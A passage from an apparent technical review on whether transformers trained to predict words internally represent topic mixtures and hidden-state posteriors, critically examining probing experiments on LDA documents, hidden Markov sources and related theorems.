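Luo and colleagues tested the one-word case on synthetic documents with 20 topics, a 5,000-word vocabulary and an average length of 30 or 60 words. They estimated topic proportions by multiplying the network's output by the pseudo-inverse of the true topic-word matrix, then compared the estimate with a posterior mean obtained by sampling. On LDA documents, the total variation distance between the two (half the sum of the absolute differences in proportions) was 0.076 when the topics were most distinct and 0.136 when they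 were most alike. With the most distinct topics, the estimate identified the largest topic in 90.5% of documents, compared with 91.5% for sampling with the correct prior.

The network learned what it needed about the prior from the training documents. Sampling requires the analyst to specify a prior. When Luo and colleagues wrongly assumed a correlated topic model, in which certain topics tend to occur together, the distance on the same LDA documents rose to 0.206. The network's results are good for the output probabilities, but they don't show that a probe would succeed on the hidden states, because the readout used the true topics and started from the output.

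### Why the result doesn't carry over to hidden states

A transformer's final step takes the inner product of the last hidden state h with an output vector u for each word, exponentiates the results and scales them to sum to one. This is the softmax function. For any two words w and v it implies

log p(w) − log p(v) = h · (u_w − u_v)

So a linear probe on h can recover differences between log-probabilities, but the theorem of Luo and colleagues requires weighted sums of the probabilities themselves. Under LDA, the probabilities, but not their logarithms, are linear in the posterior mean of θ.

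How much this matters depends on how far the topics overlap. The table shows log p(a) − log p(d) in two cases. In the first, the two-topic example, "a" has probability 0.4 under topic 1 and 0.1 under topic 2, and "d" has the reverse. In the second, those probabilities are 0.499 and 0.001.

| Posterior mean of θ | Overlapping topics | Nearly disjoint topics |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.39 | −6.21 |
| 0.1 | −1.05 | −2.18 |
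| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 2.18 |
| 1 | 1.39 | 6.21 |

A straight line through the end points recovers the posterior mean to within 0.03 when the topics overlap, but when they are nearly disjoint, it gives about 0.68 for a posterior mean of 0.9.

A probe with its own softmax output does better in the second case. Suppose every topic k has an anchor word with probability bₖ under that topic. The posterior mean of θₖ is then the predicted probability of the anchor word divided by bₖ, and its logarithm is linear in h apart from a term shared by all topics. The probe's softmax exponentiates K such linear functions and normalizes them to sum to one, which cancels the shared term and gives the posterior means exactly. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier of this form, which converts K weighted sums into proportions. Luo and colleagues could do without anchor words, but a softmax probe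 on hidden states only approximates the posterior means without them.

The transformer may also hold the mixture in linear form at an earlier layer. In *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) met the same mismatch when they designed a transformer whose attention layers produce a weighted average of probabilities. They note that a standard transformer's feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately, could learn to take the logarithm before the softmax. A probe placed before that layer could then find the average itself. D'Angelo and Flammarion avoided the problem by removing the softmax from the output and training with squared error.

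Two recent theorems describe hidden states directly. In *I Predict Therefore I Am*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) treat the latent variable as a discrete "concept", such as whether a text is about sports or politics. They prove that the last hidden state of an optimal next-token predictor is approximately linear in the logarithms of the concepts' posterior probabilities. In *Concept Component Analysis*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) extend this result to a sum with a separate term for each concept, and use the sum to design a method for extracting concepts without labels.

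Both theorems assume that the text determines the concepts almost with certainty, that the output vectors are varied enough, and that the probabilities of the concepts given a single token hardly depend on which token it is. LDA's topics fit these assumptions badly. The mixture θ is continuous, so the theorems apply at best to documents with a single topic. Even then, the last assumption fails in the two-topic example. If each document used only topic 1 or only topic 2, topic 1 would have a probability of 80% given "a" alone and 20% given "d" alone.

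The approximation fails there. As the probability of topic 2 falls from 1% to 0.01%, its logarithm drops by 4.6, but log p(a) − log p(d) rises by only 0.04. The next-word probabilities barely change over this range, so an optimal predictor can leave its hidden state almost unchanged.

### Where a one-layer transformer stores the topics

The results so far assume an optimal predictor and do not show how a network might implement it. Li, Li and Risteski (2023), in *How Do Transformers Learn Topic Structure*, studied the weights of a transformer simple enough to analyse exactly. Their theorems concern which words belong together in the set of topics β, rather than the mixture θ of a particular document.

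The theorems assume heavily simplified data, in which topics share no words, each topic gives equal probability to its words, and each document draws equally on a few topics. Documents are infinitely long, so the word frequencies in each one match its true word probabilities exactly. The transformer has one layer and no residual connections (which normally add a layer's input to its output). It learns masked prediction with squared error instead of the usual logarithmic loss.

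In such a network, each position gathers information from the others in proportion to attention weights. The key and query matrices determine these weights, and the value matrix transforms the gathered information. Li and colleagues examine two extreme cases.

In the first, Li and colleagues fix attention to be uniform and train only the word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the input. At the optimum, a word's embedding has a larger average inner product with the embeddings of words in its own topic than with those of words in another topic. The same-topic average includes the word's inner product with itself, so a network in which every embedding resembles only itself also satisfies the theorem. Li and colleagues acknowledge this diagonal pattern as a special case.

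Because the documents are infinitely long, copying the observed word frequencies already gives a perfect prediction, so the network gains nothing by grouping words into topics.

In the second case they fix the embeddings so that every word has its own separate coordinate, and train the attention layer in two stages:

1. Attention stays uniform while the value matrix learns. With a very small penalty on large weights, the optimal matrix consists of blocks, in which every word in the context raises the prediction for all words of its topic equally.
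2. The value matrix stays fixed while attention learns. At the optimum, attention within a topic is larger on average than attention between topics, provided that documents contain enough topics. This proof lets the number of topics, both overall and per document, grow without limit.

The weight penalty selects the blocks in the first stage. Predictions are equally good whether a fixed total is spread evenly over ten entries or put in one, but spreading it makes the sum of squares ten times smaller. The resulting block matrix adds up the context words belonging to each topic, which amounts to estimating the document's topic mixture.

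The two stages approximate what happens when all the weights train together from near zero. The gradient for the key matrix contains the query matrix as a factor, and vice versa. These factors start near zero, so both matrices barely change at first. The value matrix is not slowed in this way, and in one set of runs it grew mostly in the first 400 steps, while the key and query matrices grew over the next 600.

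Li and colleagues then relaxed several assumptions in experiments. They drew topic mixtures from a Dirichlet distribution with α = 0.1 and generated documents of 100 to 150 words from ten topics of ten words each. The block pattern, sometimes in its diagonal form, appeared with both squared and logarithmic loss and with two optimisers. When they trained all the attention matrices jointly, attention was also higher on average between words of the same topic than between words of different topics.

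For natural text, they fitted LDA with 100 topics to a sample of Wikipedia, kept only the most probable words of each topic, and assigned each word to one topic. For each of five pretrained models, they divided the average similarity between words of the same topic by the average similarity between words of different topics, and they computed the same ratio for attention. The table gives the results for the strictest selection, which kept about 15 words per topic for BERT.

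| Model | Embedding similarity, same topic ÷ different topic | Attention, same topic ÷ different topic |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.21 | 1.32 |
| ALBERT | 5.64 | 1.33 |
| BART | 2.80 | 1.35 |
| ELECTRA | 5.98 | 2.14 |
| RoBERTa | 6.44 | 1.40 |
| BERT, random weights | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The random-weights row is a cleaner baseline than the untrained networks in probing studies, because this comparison trains no probe that could exploit random features. Training clearly produced the differences. The ratios can't be used to rank the models, since a ratio is also large when different topics have near-zero similarity. None of the five models is a pure next-token predictor, and the word selection favours unambiguous words such as "Mozart" and "calculus". The effect for BERT shrinks from 1.21 to 1.11 with four times as many words per topic.

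### What gradient training on ordinary text stores

Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, removed many of these simplifications. They analyse next-token prediction on natural text, with logarithmic loss, several attention layers, residual connections and all weights training at once. Their model still has no feed-forward layers. They prove that early in training, its weights stay close to formulas built from three statistics of the training text:

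- how often one token directly follows another
- how similar two tokens are in the tokens that come before them, which makes "happy" and "sad" interchangeable
- how often one token appears anywhere earlier in the text than another, which links "fish" to "pond" and "lake"

The last of these is close to what a topic model learns from, because words that share a topic tend to occur in the same documents. It enters the value matrix, where Li and colleagues found their topic blocks. So ordinary next-token training begins by storing topic-like associations, even without disjoint topics or frozen components. But these associations are between pairs of tokens, and they combine subject matter with grammar. They don't provide a fixed number of topics or a topic mixture for each document.

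For a three-layer model reading 200 tokens with a learning rate of 0.005, the proof's guarantee lasts about five gradient steps. In practice, the formulas stay accurate for much longer. Im and colleagues trained such a model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and the cosine similarity between predicted and actual weights stayed above 0.998 for 100 epochs. With a learning rate ten times larger, it was still above 0.7 after 100 epochs, when the loss had fallen from 8.00, the value for guessing uniformly among 3,000 words, to 5.35. In Pythia-1.4B, a standard language model with feed-forward layers, the match was strong early in training and then weakened, starting in the earlier layers.

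*Dynamics of Spontaneous Topic Changes in Next Token Prediction with Self-Attention* (Jia and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2025) proves that a one-layer model trained on next-token prediction with two topics keeps the attention priorities of whichever topic its input belongs to. The paper defines a topic as a set of priority relations between tokens, so the result doesn't concern LDA's mixtures.

### An algorithm for inferring a mixture

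A transformer also needs a procedure for inferring the mixture from the context, and D'Angelo and Flammarion give an explicit one for a related problem. In their sequences, each token depends on one of the previous m tokens, chosen at random with probabilities λ. Each sequence has its own λ, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, but all sequences share one table of transition probabilities. The weights λ correspond to θ in LDA, and the shared table to β. As in LDA, the best prediction depends on λ only through its posterior mean.

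They construct a three-layer transformer that estimates λ as follows:

1. For each token seen so far, the first layer computes how probable it is that each of the m earlier positions produced it, treating all positions as equally likely beforehand.
2. The second layer averages these probabilities over the sequence.
3. The third layer multiplies the averages by a constant, exponentiates them and scales them to sum to one. It uses the results as attention weights to combine the m predictions.

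This is one step of mirror descent, an optimisation method suited to quantities that sum to one. D'Angelo and Flammarion prove that, for a suitable step size, the result agrees with the posterior mean to first order when the evidence is weak.

The same calculation works for the two-topic example. With equal topic proportions, "a" has probability 0.8 of coming from topic 1 and "b" has 0.6. Summing each topic's probabilities over the context "a a b" gives 2.2 for topic 1 and 0.8 for topic 2. The theorem's step size multiplies each total by 2/3 before exponentiation, which gives topic 1 a weight of 0.718, compared with an exact posterior mean of 0.700. After a single "a", the estimate is 0.599 and the exact value is 0.600.

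In small experiments, three-layer transformers trained from scratch predicted about as well as the one-step estimate and developed attention patterns like those in the construction. On long sequences, one step is noticeably less accurate than the Bayesian prediction. Five-layer transformers did about as well as two steps. The vocabulary had only five tokens, m was between 3 and 5, and the mixture was over positions rather than topics. The results show that gradient training can find an algorithm that infers the mixture, and they suggest where to look for its parts. In this construction, the averages are in the hidden state after the second layer, but the estimated weights first appear as attention weights, which a probe on hidden states doesn't examine.

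### From theorems to trained networks

A trained network never reaches the exact optimum, so Luo and colleagues also prove that if the loss is within ε of its minimum, the squared error of the best linear readout is at most a constant times ε. The constant grows as the topics become more alike. For example, if two topics give "a" probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, an error of 0.01 in the predicted probability of "a" shifts the estimate of θ by about 0.03. If the probabilities are 0.26 and 0.24, the same error shifts it by 0.5.

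The guarantee is useful only when ε is very small. In the two-topic example, a standard inequality bounds the error in the posterior mean by 1.25√(2ε). The network in the previous section that predicted without using topics after "a a b" had an excess loss of 0.016 nats, which gives a bound of 0.22. Its actual error was 0.20. So a network can get within 0.016 nats of the best possible loss while encoding nothing about the topic.

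Nobody knows the minimum loss for Wikipedia or news text, so nobody can calculate ε for GPT-2 or Llama 2. A low loss by itself is therefore weak evidence that such a model represents topics, especially since much of the loss depends on grammar and phrasing. For documents generated by LDA, an experimenter can approximate the optimal prediction by sampling and measure how far the network's prediction is from it.

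Theorems about simplified transformers have a different limitation, because several arrangements of weights can predict equally well. Li and colleagues found that a one-layer network could achieve nearly the lowest possible loss by storing topics in either its embeddings or its attention layer, depending on which they trained. If a researcher finds no topic structure in one component of a trained model, it may be in another.

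## Probing models trained on synthetic documents whose topics are known

The argument from de Finetti's theorem applies fully to documents generated with LDA, and the experimenter knows each document's true topic mixture, θ. *Deep de Finetti*, by Zhang and colleagues, begins with an experiment on such documents, the most direct test of whether next-token training leads a network to encode θ. A linear probe recovered the mixtures from their transformer quite well, but a much simpler model that never predicts a word scored higher, which makes the result hard to interpret.

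### Recovering five known topics

Zhang and colleagues generated N = 10,000 documents of T = 100 words each from a topic model with K = 5 topics and a vocabulary of V = 1,000 words. They trained a four-layer transformer from scratch on these documents to predict the next word, and trained BERT-tiny on them to fill in masked words. Both networks have a little over 600,000 weights and 128-dimensional hidden states. They then froze the networks and trained a linear softmax probe on 1,000 new documents to predict the topic mixture θ that had generated each one, and tested it on another 1,000. Because the true θ is known, the result doesn't depend on the quality of a fitted topic model.

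They repeated the experiment for three values of α and compared the probes with LDA and with a word embedder, which is explained below. In the table, squared error is summed over the five topics, and total variation is the distance that Luo and colleagues also used. The last column, derived from the variance of the Dirichlet distribution, gives the share of squared error that a method removes compared with always answering 20% for every topic.

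| α | Method | Largest topic correct | Squared error | Total variation | Squared error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Transformer | 82.8% | 0.041 | 0.141 | 82% |
| 0.5 | BERT | 83.6% | 0.036 | 0.131 | 84% |
| 0.5 | LDA | 87.0% | 0.029 | 0.117 | 87% |
| 0.5 | Word embedder | 85.8% | 0.030 | 0.119 | 87% |
| 0.8 | Transformer | 75.5% | 0.044 | 0.144 | 73% |
| 0.8 | BERT | 51.5% | 0.111 | 0.233 | 31% |
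| 0.8 | LDA | 82.6% | 0.036 | 0.133 | 78% |
| 0.8 | Word embedder | 80.9% | 0.029 | 0.116 | 82% |
| 1 | Transformer | 70.5% | 0.045 | 0.146 | 66% |
| 1 | BERT | 46.6% | 0.100 | 0.222 | 25% |
| 1 | LDA | 79.6% | 0.045 | 0.147 | 66% |
| 1 | Word embedder | 79.4% | 0.027 | 0.113 | 80% |

Random guessing would identify the largest topic in 20% of documents, so the decoding claim holds for the transformer at every setting. Its accuracy falls by 12 points between α = 0.5 and α = 1, partly because the largest topic becomes harder to identify. At α = 1, the proportions of the two largest topics differ by less than 0.1 in 34% of documents. Even if the five topics shared no words, a sample of 100 words would identify the largest one only about 90% of the time.

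The transformer's errors on the full mixture hardly change with α, but a constant guess becomes more accurate at higher α because the mixtures vary less. The probe's advantage over the constant guess therefore shrinks, from removing 82% of its squared error at α = 0.5 to removing 66% at α = 1.

No method could remove all of the error, because a document's words determine only a posterior on θ, and a network can't encode more about the mixture than its input contains. Scores against the true θ therefore combine the uncertainty that remains after 100 words with any error the network or the probe adds. Comparing the probe's predictions with the exact posterior mean would separate the two, but Zhang and colleagues didn't make that comparison.

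### Why a word embedder scores higher than the transformer

The word embedder is a table that assigns a vector of 128 numbers to each of the 1,000 words. Zhang and colleagues trained the table and the probe together to predict the topic mixture. The model has no attention and never predicts a word, yet its accuracy was 3.0, 5.4 and 8.9 points higher than the transformer's at the three values of α.

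Five topics can be represented with far fewer than 128 numbers. In effect, the word embedder gives each word five scores, sums them over the document and applies a softmax. The one-step algorithm that D'Angelo and Flammarion built into a transformer has the same form, and in the two-topic example it came close to the exact posterior mean. Summing word scores is therefore close to Bayesian inference when the documents come from LDA, and a model that learns the scores from labelled examples should do it well.

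At α = 1, the word embedder's squared error was 0.027 and LDA's was 0.045, so LDA can't be the upper bound on performance that Zhang and colleagues intended. Given the true topics and the true α, the posterior mean has the smallest expected squared error of any estimate based on the words, so the LDA estimates must have been some way from that posterior mean. The lowest achievable expected error is unknown, but it is no higher than the word embedder's.

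As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, and as the comparison suggests, the transformer may merely give each word a distinctive vector, while the probe learns which words go with which topic. If so, the result would reflect what the probe learned from its 1,000 labelled documents.

The word embedder had a large advantage, though, because its training could adjust all 128,000 entries of the table to fit the mixtures, while the transformer's probe had only 645 adjustable weights. If the word vectors are arbitrary, that is too few weights to give 1,000 words the scores they need. If all words are about equally common, an average of random 128-number vectors keeps roughly 128/1,000 of the information that the word counts carry about the topics, which is like reading 13 words of the document instead of 100.

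By a rough calculation, a probe on averaged random vectors would have a squared error of about 0.12 at α = 0.5, 0.10 at α = 0.8 and 0.09 at α = 1. The transformer's errors are between a third and a half of these. The calculation treats the problem as Gaussian and assumes that the word embedder's error is the lowest possible from the full word counts. Zhang and colleagues could have measured the error by probing an untrained transformer, but they used that baseline only on natural text.

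The transformer also falls further behind the word embedder as α rises, removing 5 percentage points less of the squared error at α = 0.5 and 14 points less at α = 1. The documents contain the missing information, but a linear probe can't recover it from the last hidden state. One likely reason is that topic mixtures become more even as α rises, which brings each document's word probabilities closer to the collection's average, so tracking θ improves the network's predictions less.

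A corpus with only five topics may well lead a network to learn them, since *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026), a theoretical study of single-topic documents, reports that transformers specialise in the training topics when data diversity is low.

### Crossing five topic models with five networks

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the probe was learning the topics itself rather than decoding what the network had learned. They created five topic models at α = 0.5, generated a dataset from each, and trained one transformer and one BERT on every dataset. They then trained five probes on each network, one for each dataset's topics. This gave 25 combinations of network and probe for each architecture, five of which used the same topic model for both. If the networks only gave words distinctive vectors, the probes should do about as well in the other 20.

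The transformer's probes did well only in the five matching pairs. BERT's also did better in the matching pairs, but the contrast was weaker.

For the transformer, this is good evidence for the training claim. The architecture and probing method are the same in all 25 combinations, so the advantage of the matching pairs has to come from what the network learned by predicting words. The result also suggests that the last hidden state mostly keeps the distinctions that matter for the topics in the network's training data. If it preserved the full word counts, a probe could regroup them to fit any topic model, but the probes fail on the other datasets. Some of that failure may occur because the network is processing documents unlike any it was trained on.

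The control doesn't show how the network computes θ. Training might only give similar vectors to words from the same topic, as in the one-layer networks that Li and colleagues analysed, and attention might then average them. Such a network would pass the test, because that average is a fair estimate of the mixture in LDA documents. An experimenter could distinguish it from a network that computes the posterior more exactly only by using contexts where the two methods give clearly different answers. The control also covers only the easiest value of α, and it doesn't test whether the network uses θ to predict the next word.

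The contrast may be weaker for BERT because of how the researchers read the hidden states. They tried several ways and kept the one that gave the best topic recovery, which was the last token for the transformer and the average over all tokens for BERT. An average over 100 positions retains some information about every word in the document, whatever the network has learned, so a probe can recover some topic information from it for any topic model. The transformer's last hidden state contains only information about the final word and what attention has added from earlier positions.

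### BERT's fall between α = 0.5 and α = 0.8

BERT does slightly better than the transformer at α = 0.5, but its accuracy drops from 83.6% to 51.5% when α rises to 0.8. Zhang and colleagues had wondered whether masked prediction would do worse because it is the less expressive objective. Lower expressiveness doesn't explain the drop very well, since it should also hurt BERT at α = 0.5. Moreover, Luo and colleagues recovered mixtures of 20 topics from networks trained with masked prediction, though they used the networks' outputs and the true topics.

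More likely, BERT never learned the topics in the two harder settings. Its squared errors there, 0.111 and 0.100, are slightly worse than the 0.10 and 0.09 estimated above for averages of random word vectors. At α = 0.5, its error is 0.036, far below the 0.12 estimated for such averages. The estimates are crude, but we would expect this pattern if training had succeeded at α = 0.5 and stalled in the other two settings.

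A masked model may stall sooner because it learns only from the words hidden during training, which is 15% of them in the standard recipe for BERT. At that rate, one pass over the 10,000 documents provides about 150,000 predictions, compared with about a million for the next-word model. The signal is also weaker at higher α, since the total variance of θ falls by 30% between α = 0.5 and α = 0.8. The appendix lists a single batch size and learning rate for both networks, so BERT may not have been trained adequately.

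Longer training would show which of these explanations is right. Until someone tries it, the experiment is weak evidence that a network learns topics better from next-token prediction than from masked prediction.

### Coins, waiting times and rectangles

The 2024 preprint of *What Should Embeddings Embed?* applies the same method to sources other than topic models. The peer-reviewed version, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in July 2025, merges this work with the topic experiments and lists both groups of authors. Its abstract adds topic mixtures in synthetic and natural documents and no longer mentions discrete hypotheses, one of the preprint's three main cases. Because the topic results and the results on other sources share authors and a design, neither is an independent replication of the other.

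All the preprint's experiments use a three-layer transformer with hidden states of 128 numbers. For the exchangeable sources, the researchers trained the transformer on 10,000 sequences of 500 items, trained the probe on 3,000 more and tested it on 1,000. The first source was the Gaussian sequences from which a probe could decode both the mean and the spread. The second was coin tosses, with a different probability of heads for each sequence. The third was exponentially distributed numbers, such as waiting times, with a different rate for each sequence.

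In the coin and exponential cases, the sum and number of items together form a sufficient statistic. Since every sequence has 500 items, the probe only had to read an average from the last hidden state, and it succeeded. This test is fairly easy, because attention in a transformer with small random weights is nearly uniform, so the last hidden state contains something like an average of the inputs even before training. The preprint reports no untrained baseline, so it is unclear how much training added. The Gaussian spread is a better test, because it also requires an average of squares.

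The researchers then changed the priors. They tested a transformer trained on coins that averaged 20% heads on coins that averaged 80%. In the Gaussian case, they moved the centre of the means from 1 to 5. The probes still recovered the statistics well, which suggests that the network summarises each sequence instead of matching it to typical training examples. But a running average would also carry over to new data, so the experiment still needs a baseline.

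The check for memorised tokens addresses a doubt similar to the one about word vectors. The hidden state at the tenth position gave only rough values for the first nine numbers, so the network probably doesn't store a transcript of its input for the probe to use. The check can't distinguish a learned statistic from a simple running total, because for the coins and the exponential numbers the total is the statistic. For LDA documents, the equivalent of a transcript would be the complete word counts, and the crossed control is the more useful test for those.

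A fourth source is closer to a topic model in which each document has only one topic. Each sequence consists of points drawn uniformly from one rectangle on a seven-by-seven grid. The researchers trained the transformer on 20,000 sequences, then trained the probe on 19,000 to recover the posterior over all 784 possible rectangles.

The most probable rectangle is always the smallest one on the grid that contains all the points, so one can calculate how often an ideal observer would name the correct rectangle.

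| Grid | Points per sequence | Probe's accuracy | Ideal observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal blocks | 20 | 87.3% | about 98% |
| Equal blocks | 50 | 99.5% | above 99% |
| Unequal blocks | 20 | 66.0% | above 90% |
| Unequal blocks | 50 | 88.5% | above 99% |

These scores are impressive given 784 options, but the probe falls well short of what the data allow on the unequal grid, where some blocks are less than half as wide as others. The shortfall could come from the network or from the linear readout.

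A two-dimensional plot of the hidden states shows them arranged by the rectangle's centre and extent, rather than in 784 unrelated clusters. The network seems to represent the hypotheses compactly. Such a representation would first blur fine distinctions between neighbouring rectangles.

### Sources whose state changes from token to token

A word embedder can do well on LDA documents because word order doesn't matter in them. It would do much worse on sequences from hidden Markov models, where order matters because an unobserved state changes from step to step. The preprint tests these models with four states and a vocabulary of 64 tokens. According to the theory, the network's hidden state should contain the posterior for the source's next state.

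The researchers tried to decode this posterior and two related quantities from the network's hidden state, once before the network received token n + 1 and once after. The table gives the average accuracy over ten runs in the setting where the four source states were more distinct.

| Quantity to decode | Before token n + 1 | After token n + 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior for source state n + 1, given n tokens | 90.8% | 66.6% |
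| Posterior for source state n + 1, given n + 1 tokens | 53.2% | 86.5% |
| Source state n + 1 on the most likely path through the whole sequence | 59.8% | 80.8% |

The quantity that the theory singles out has the highest score, and its score was about as high (90.4%) when the source states were less distinct. The gap between 91% and 53% makes the comparison look more clear-cut than it is, because the two low scores in the "before" column are for quantities that depend on token n + 1. The network hadn't received that token yet, so no probe could have decoded them fully.

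The 86.5% is a fairer comparison, and it is also what we would expect from the theory. After token n + 1, the network needs the posterior for source state n + 2, which is the posterior for state n + 1 multiplied by the source's table of transition probabilities. A linear probe can usually undo that multiplication, but doing so amplifies any errors. The squared errors are consistent with this explanation: 0.066 for the updated posterior and 0.011 for the one the network needs directly.

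The 66.6% score suggests that the network tends to replace its earlier posterior when a new token arrives instead of keeping both the old and the new one. But the score had a standard deviation of 21 points across runs, so this tendency depends heavily on the particular source.

### The geometry of belief states

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* tests the more detailed prediction that, for hidden Markov sources, the network's hidden states reproduce the whole arrangement of an ideal observer's belief states, including the distances between them. A belief state is the posterior over the source's current state. When a token arrives, the observer multiplies the belief by that token's table of transition probabilities and rescales the result to sum to one.

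The main test source, Mess3, has three states and emits the tokens A, B and C. The observer initially assigns each state a probability of one third. The table follows from the source's transition probabilities.

| Tokens so far | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| A A | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| A B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |
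| B A | 0.593 | 0.355 | 0.052 |

The sequences "A B" and "B A" lead to different beliefs, so adding up a fixed score for each token could not produce these beliefs. The beliefs after all possible sequences, plotted as points in a triangle, form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

The researchers trained a four-layer transformer on sequences of ten tokens. They then fitted a linear regression to predict the three belief probabilities from the last layer's hidden states, each a vector of 64 numbers. The predicted points closely reproduced the fractal.

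Three controls suggest that the regression did not create this pattern. The pattern emerged gradually during training, as the regression's error fell. The synthetic topic experiment lacks this comparison with a less trained network. A regression fitted to 20% of the sequences worked about equally well on the other 80%. When the researchers randomly reassigned the beliefs to different sequences, the regression placed every point near the centre of the triangle.

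A second source, RRXOR, shows what happens to information that doesn't affect the next token. It repeatedly emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they agree. An observer who doesn't know where in the cycle the sequence began can be in 36 different belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next bit. The contexts "a d" and "b c" in the two-topic example also lead to different belief states with the same next-token probabilities.

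A linear regression could recover these 36 beliefs from all the layers combined, but no single layer, including the final one, represented them well. Distances between the true beliefs explained the distances between the recovered points with an R² of 0.95, while distances between next-token probabilities explained them with an R² of only 0.31. So the network keeps distinctions that matter only for tokens after the next one, and it can drop them from the last hidden state.

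If the same holds for topics, a transformer trained on LDA documents may encode uncertainty about θ across several layers. Zhang and colleagues could not have detected this in their synthetic experiment, because they probed only the final layer and compared the probe's output with θ itself.

The linear form of the representation is an empirical result. The paper cites a transformer with hand-set weights that predicts RRXOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Networks trained by gradient descent seem to tend toward linear solutions, but the theory of optimal prediction doesn't explain why. The regression shows only that the beliefs are present, and the researchers say they did not test whether the network uses them to perform Bayesian updates.

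Mess3 and RRXOR keep moving between a few states, which they visit in fixed proportions over a long sequence, whereas each LDA document has its own θ that stays the same from the first word to the last. The posterior on θ therefore narrows as the text goes on. The researchers expect their framework to extend to such cases but restricted their experiments to the simpler ones. The posterior on θ also ranges over a continuum of topic mixtures. A network's hidden state could not represent it in full, so the network would have to compress it.

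Their sources had at most five states and three tokens, so they were much simpler than text. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) uses documents that resemble ordinary writing but depend on a latent variable with eight states. The researchers fitted a regression to predict an optimal observer's posterior from the model's hidden states, using 4,000 documents for fitting and 1,000 other documents for testing. At the best layer, the regression explained 49% of the variance in the posterior. Its most probable state was the true one 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the optimal observer.

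One control model had seen the eight states just as often, and it could also identify the current state reasonably well after enough tokens. By then the posterior puts nearly all its probability on one state, so a model can identify the right state without representing uncertainty in detail. A model can likewise identify the top topic of an LDA document without such a representation, especially at small α, where one topic usually dominates.

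## When a next-token predictor learns the topics and when it only counts words

A network can predict documents generated by a topic model fairly well without learning any topics. If "patient" has already appeared twice, the network can raise the probability that it appears again. It needs the topics only to predict related words that haven't appeared yet, such as "doctor". In *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, published in October 2026, Francesco Cagnetta and Casper Christensen calculate how much text a network must see before it counts words or learns the topics, and test the answer on small transformers.

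Their documents are simpler than LDA's. Each document uses a single topic, chosen with equal probability from K, and its T words are drawn independently from that topic. The topics come from a Dirichlet distribution with η = 1, so every list of V word probabilities is equally likely.

### Two ways to predict the next word

Let C(w) be the number of times word w has occurred in the n words so far. A network that has stored the topics can infer which one the document uses. By Bayes' rule, the probability of topic k is

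p(k | x₁, …, xₙ) = Πᵥ βₖ(v)^C(v) / Σⱼ Πᵥ βⱼ(v)^C(v)

where the products run over all words v in the vocabulary. The next-word probability averages over the topics:

p(w | x₁, …, xₙ) = Σₖ p(k | x₁, …, xₙ) βₖ(w)

No predictor does better than this topic-storing one on documents from the training topics. The counting predictor uses only the current document:

p(w | x₁, …, xₙ) = (C(w) + 1) / (n + V)

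Statisticians call this add-one smoothing. It is the best predictor when the document's topic is new and all word distributions were equally likely beforehand. In terms of de Finetti's theorem, it is the posterior predictive distribution for a source whose hidden word distribution F need not be built from K topics.

Suppose every document in the two-topic example used only one topic. The context "a a b" has probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.048 under topic 1 and 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002 under topic 2, so the probability of topic 1 is 96%. The table compares the resulting predictions with those from counting words and with the earlier predictions for documents that mix the two topics.

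| Predictor, after "a a b" | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 3/7 (0.429) | 2/7 (0.286) | 1/7 (0.143) | 1/7 (0.143) |
| Topic-storing, one topic per document | 0.388 | 0.296 | 0.204 | 0.112 |
| Topic-storing, mixed documents | 0.310 | 0.270 | 0.230 | 0.190 |

A model that only counts words can't rank c above d, because neither has appeared. If each document has one topic, a model that has learned the topics gives c nearly twice the probability of d.

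A model that has stored the topics also predicts well much earlier in a document than one that only counts words. Each word gives, on average, about 1 nat of evidence for the true topic over another random one, so identifying the topic takes roughly log K words, or about nine for 8,192 topics. A model that only counts words has to estimate V − 1 separate probabilities. With a vocabulary of 64 words, its loss after 128 words is still 0.15 nats per word higher than it would be with the topic known.

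The difference between the predictors disappears as the number of topics, K, grows, because there is no longer a limited set of topics to learn. An average over a very large number of random topics approaches an average over all possible word distributions, which gives the counting formula.

A probe could succeed both on a network that learns the topics and on one that only counts words. A topic's log posterior probability is Σᵥ C(v) log βₖ(v) plus a term shared by all topics, so a softmax probe could compute the exact posterior from a hidden state that encoded only the word counts linearly. Zhang and colleagues' crossed control is evidence that their transformer did more than count words.

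### How much text each predictor needs

To find out how quickly the topics can be learned, Cagnetta and Christensen analyse an ideal Bayesian learner that knows K and V and makes the best use of N training documents. The topics have K(V − 1) free parameters. The argument has three steps:

1. For a large corpus, the information it provides about the topics grows as ½K(V − 1) log N, a standard result for models with a fixed number of parameters.
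2. One more document therefore adds about K(V − 1)/(2N) nats.
3. This amount equals the extra loss on that document from not yet knowing the topics exactly. Spread over T words, it is K(V − 1)/(2NT) per word.

A rougher argument gives the same answer. Each topic generates about N/K documents, or NT/K words. Estimating V probabilities from m words adds about (V − 1)/(2m) nats of loss per prediction.

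The extra loss thus depends on NT/(KV), the number of training tokens per topic parameter. At one token per parameter, the formula gives 0.5 nats. Predicting from the true topic improves on uniform guessing by only 0.42 nats, so the formula can't apply with so little data. At ten tokens per parameter, the extra loss is 0.05 nats. A learner therefore estimates the topics well only once NT is several times KV.

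Counting needs no topics, but the network still has to discover the rule. It must learn that an "a" in the context makes another "a" more likely, and not a "d". Cagnetta and Christensen treat this as estimating a linear map from V counts to V predictions, which has about V² entries and costs V²/(2NT) nats per word. The benefit is G, the average improvement of add-one smoothing over uniform guessing across all positions in the document. Counting becomes worthwhile when the benefit exceeds the cost:

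N > V²/(2TG)

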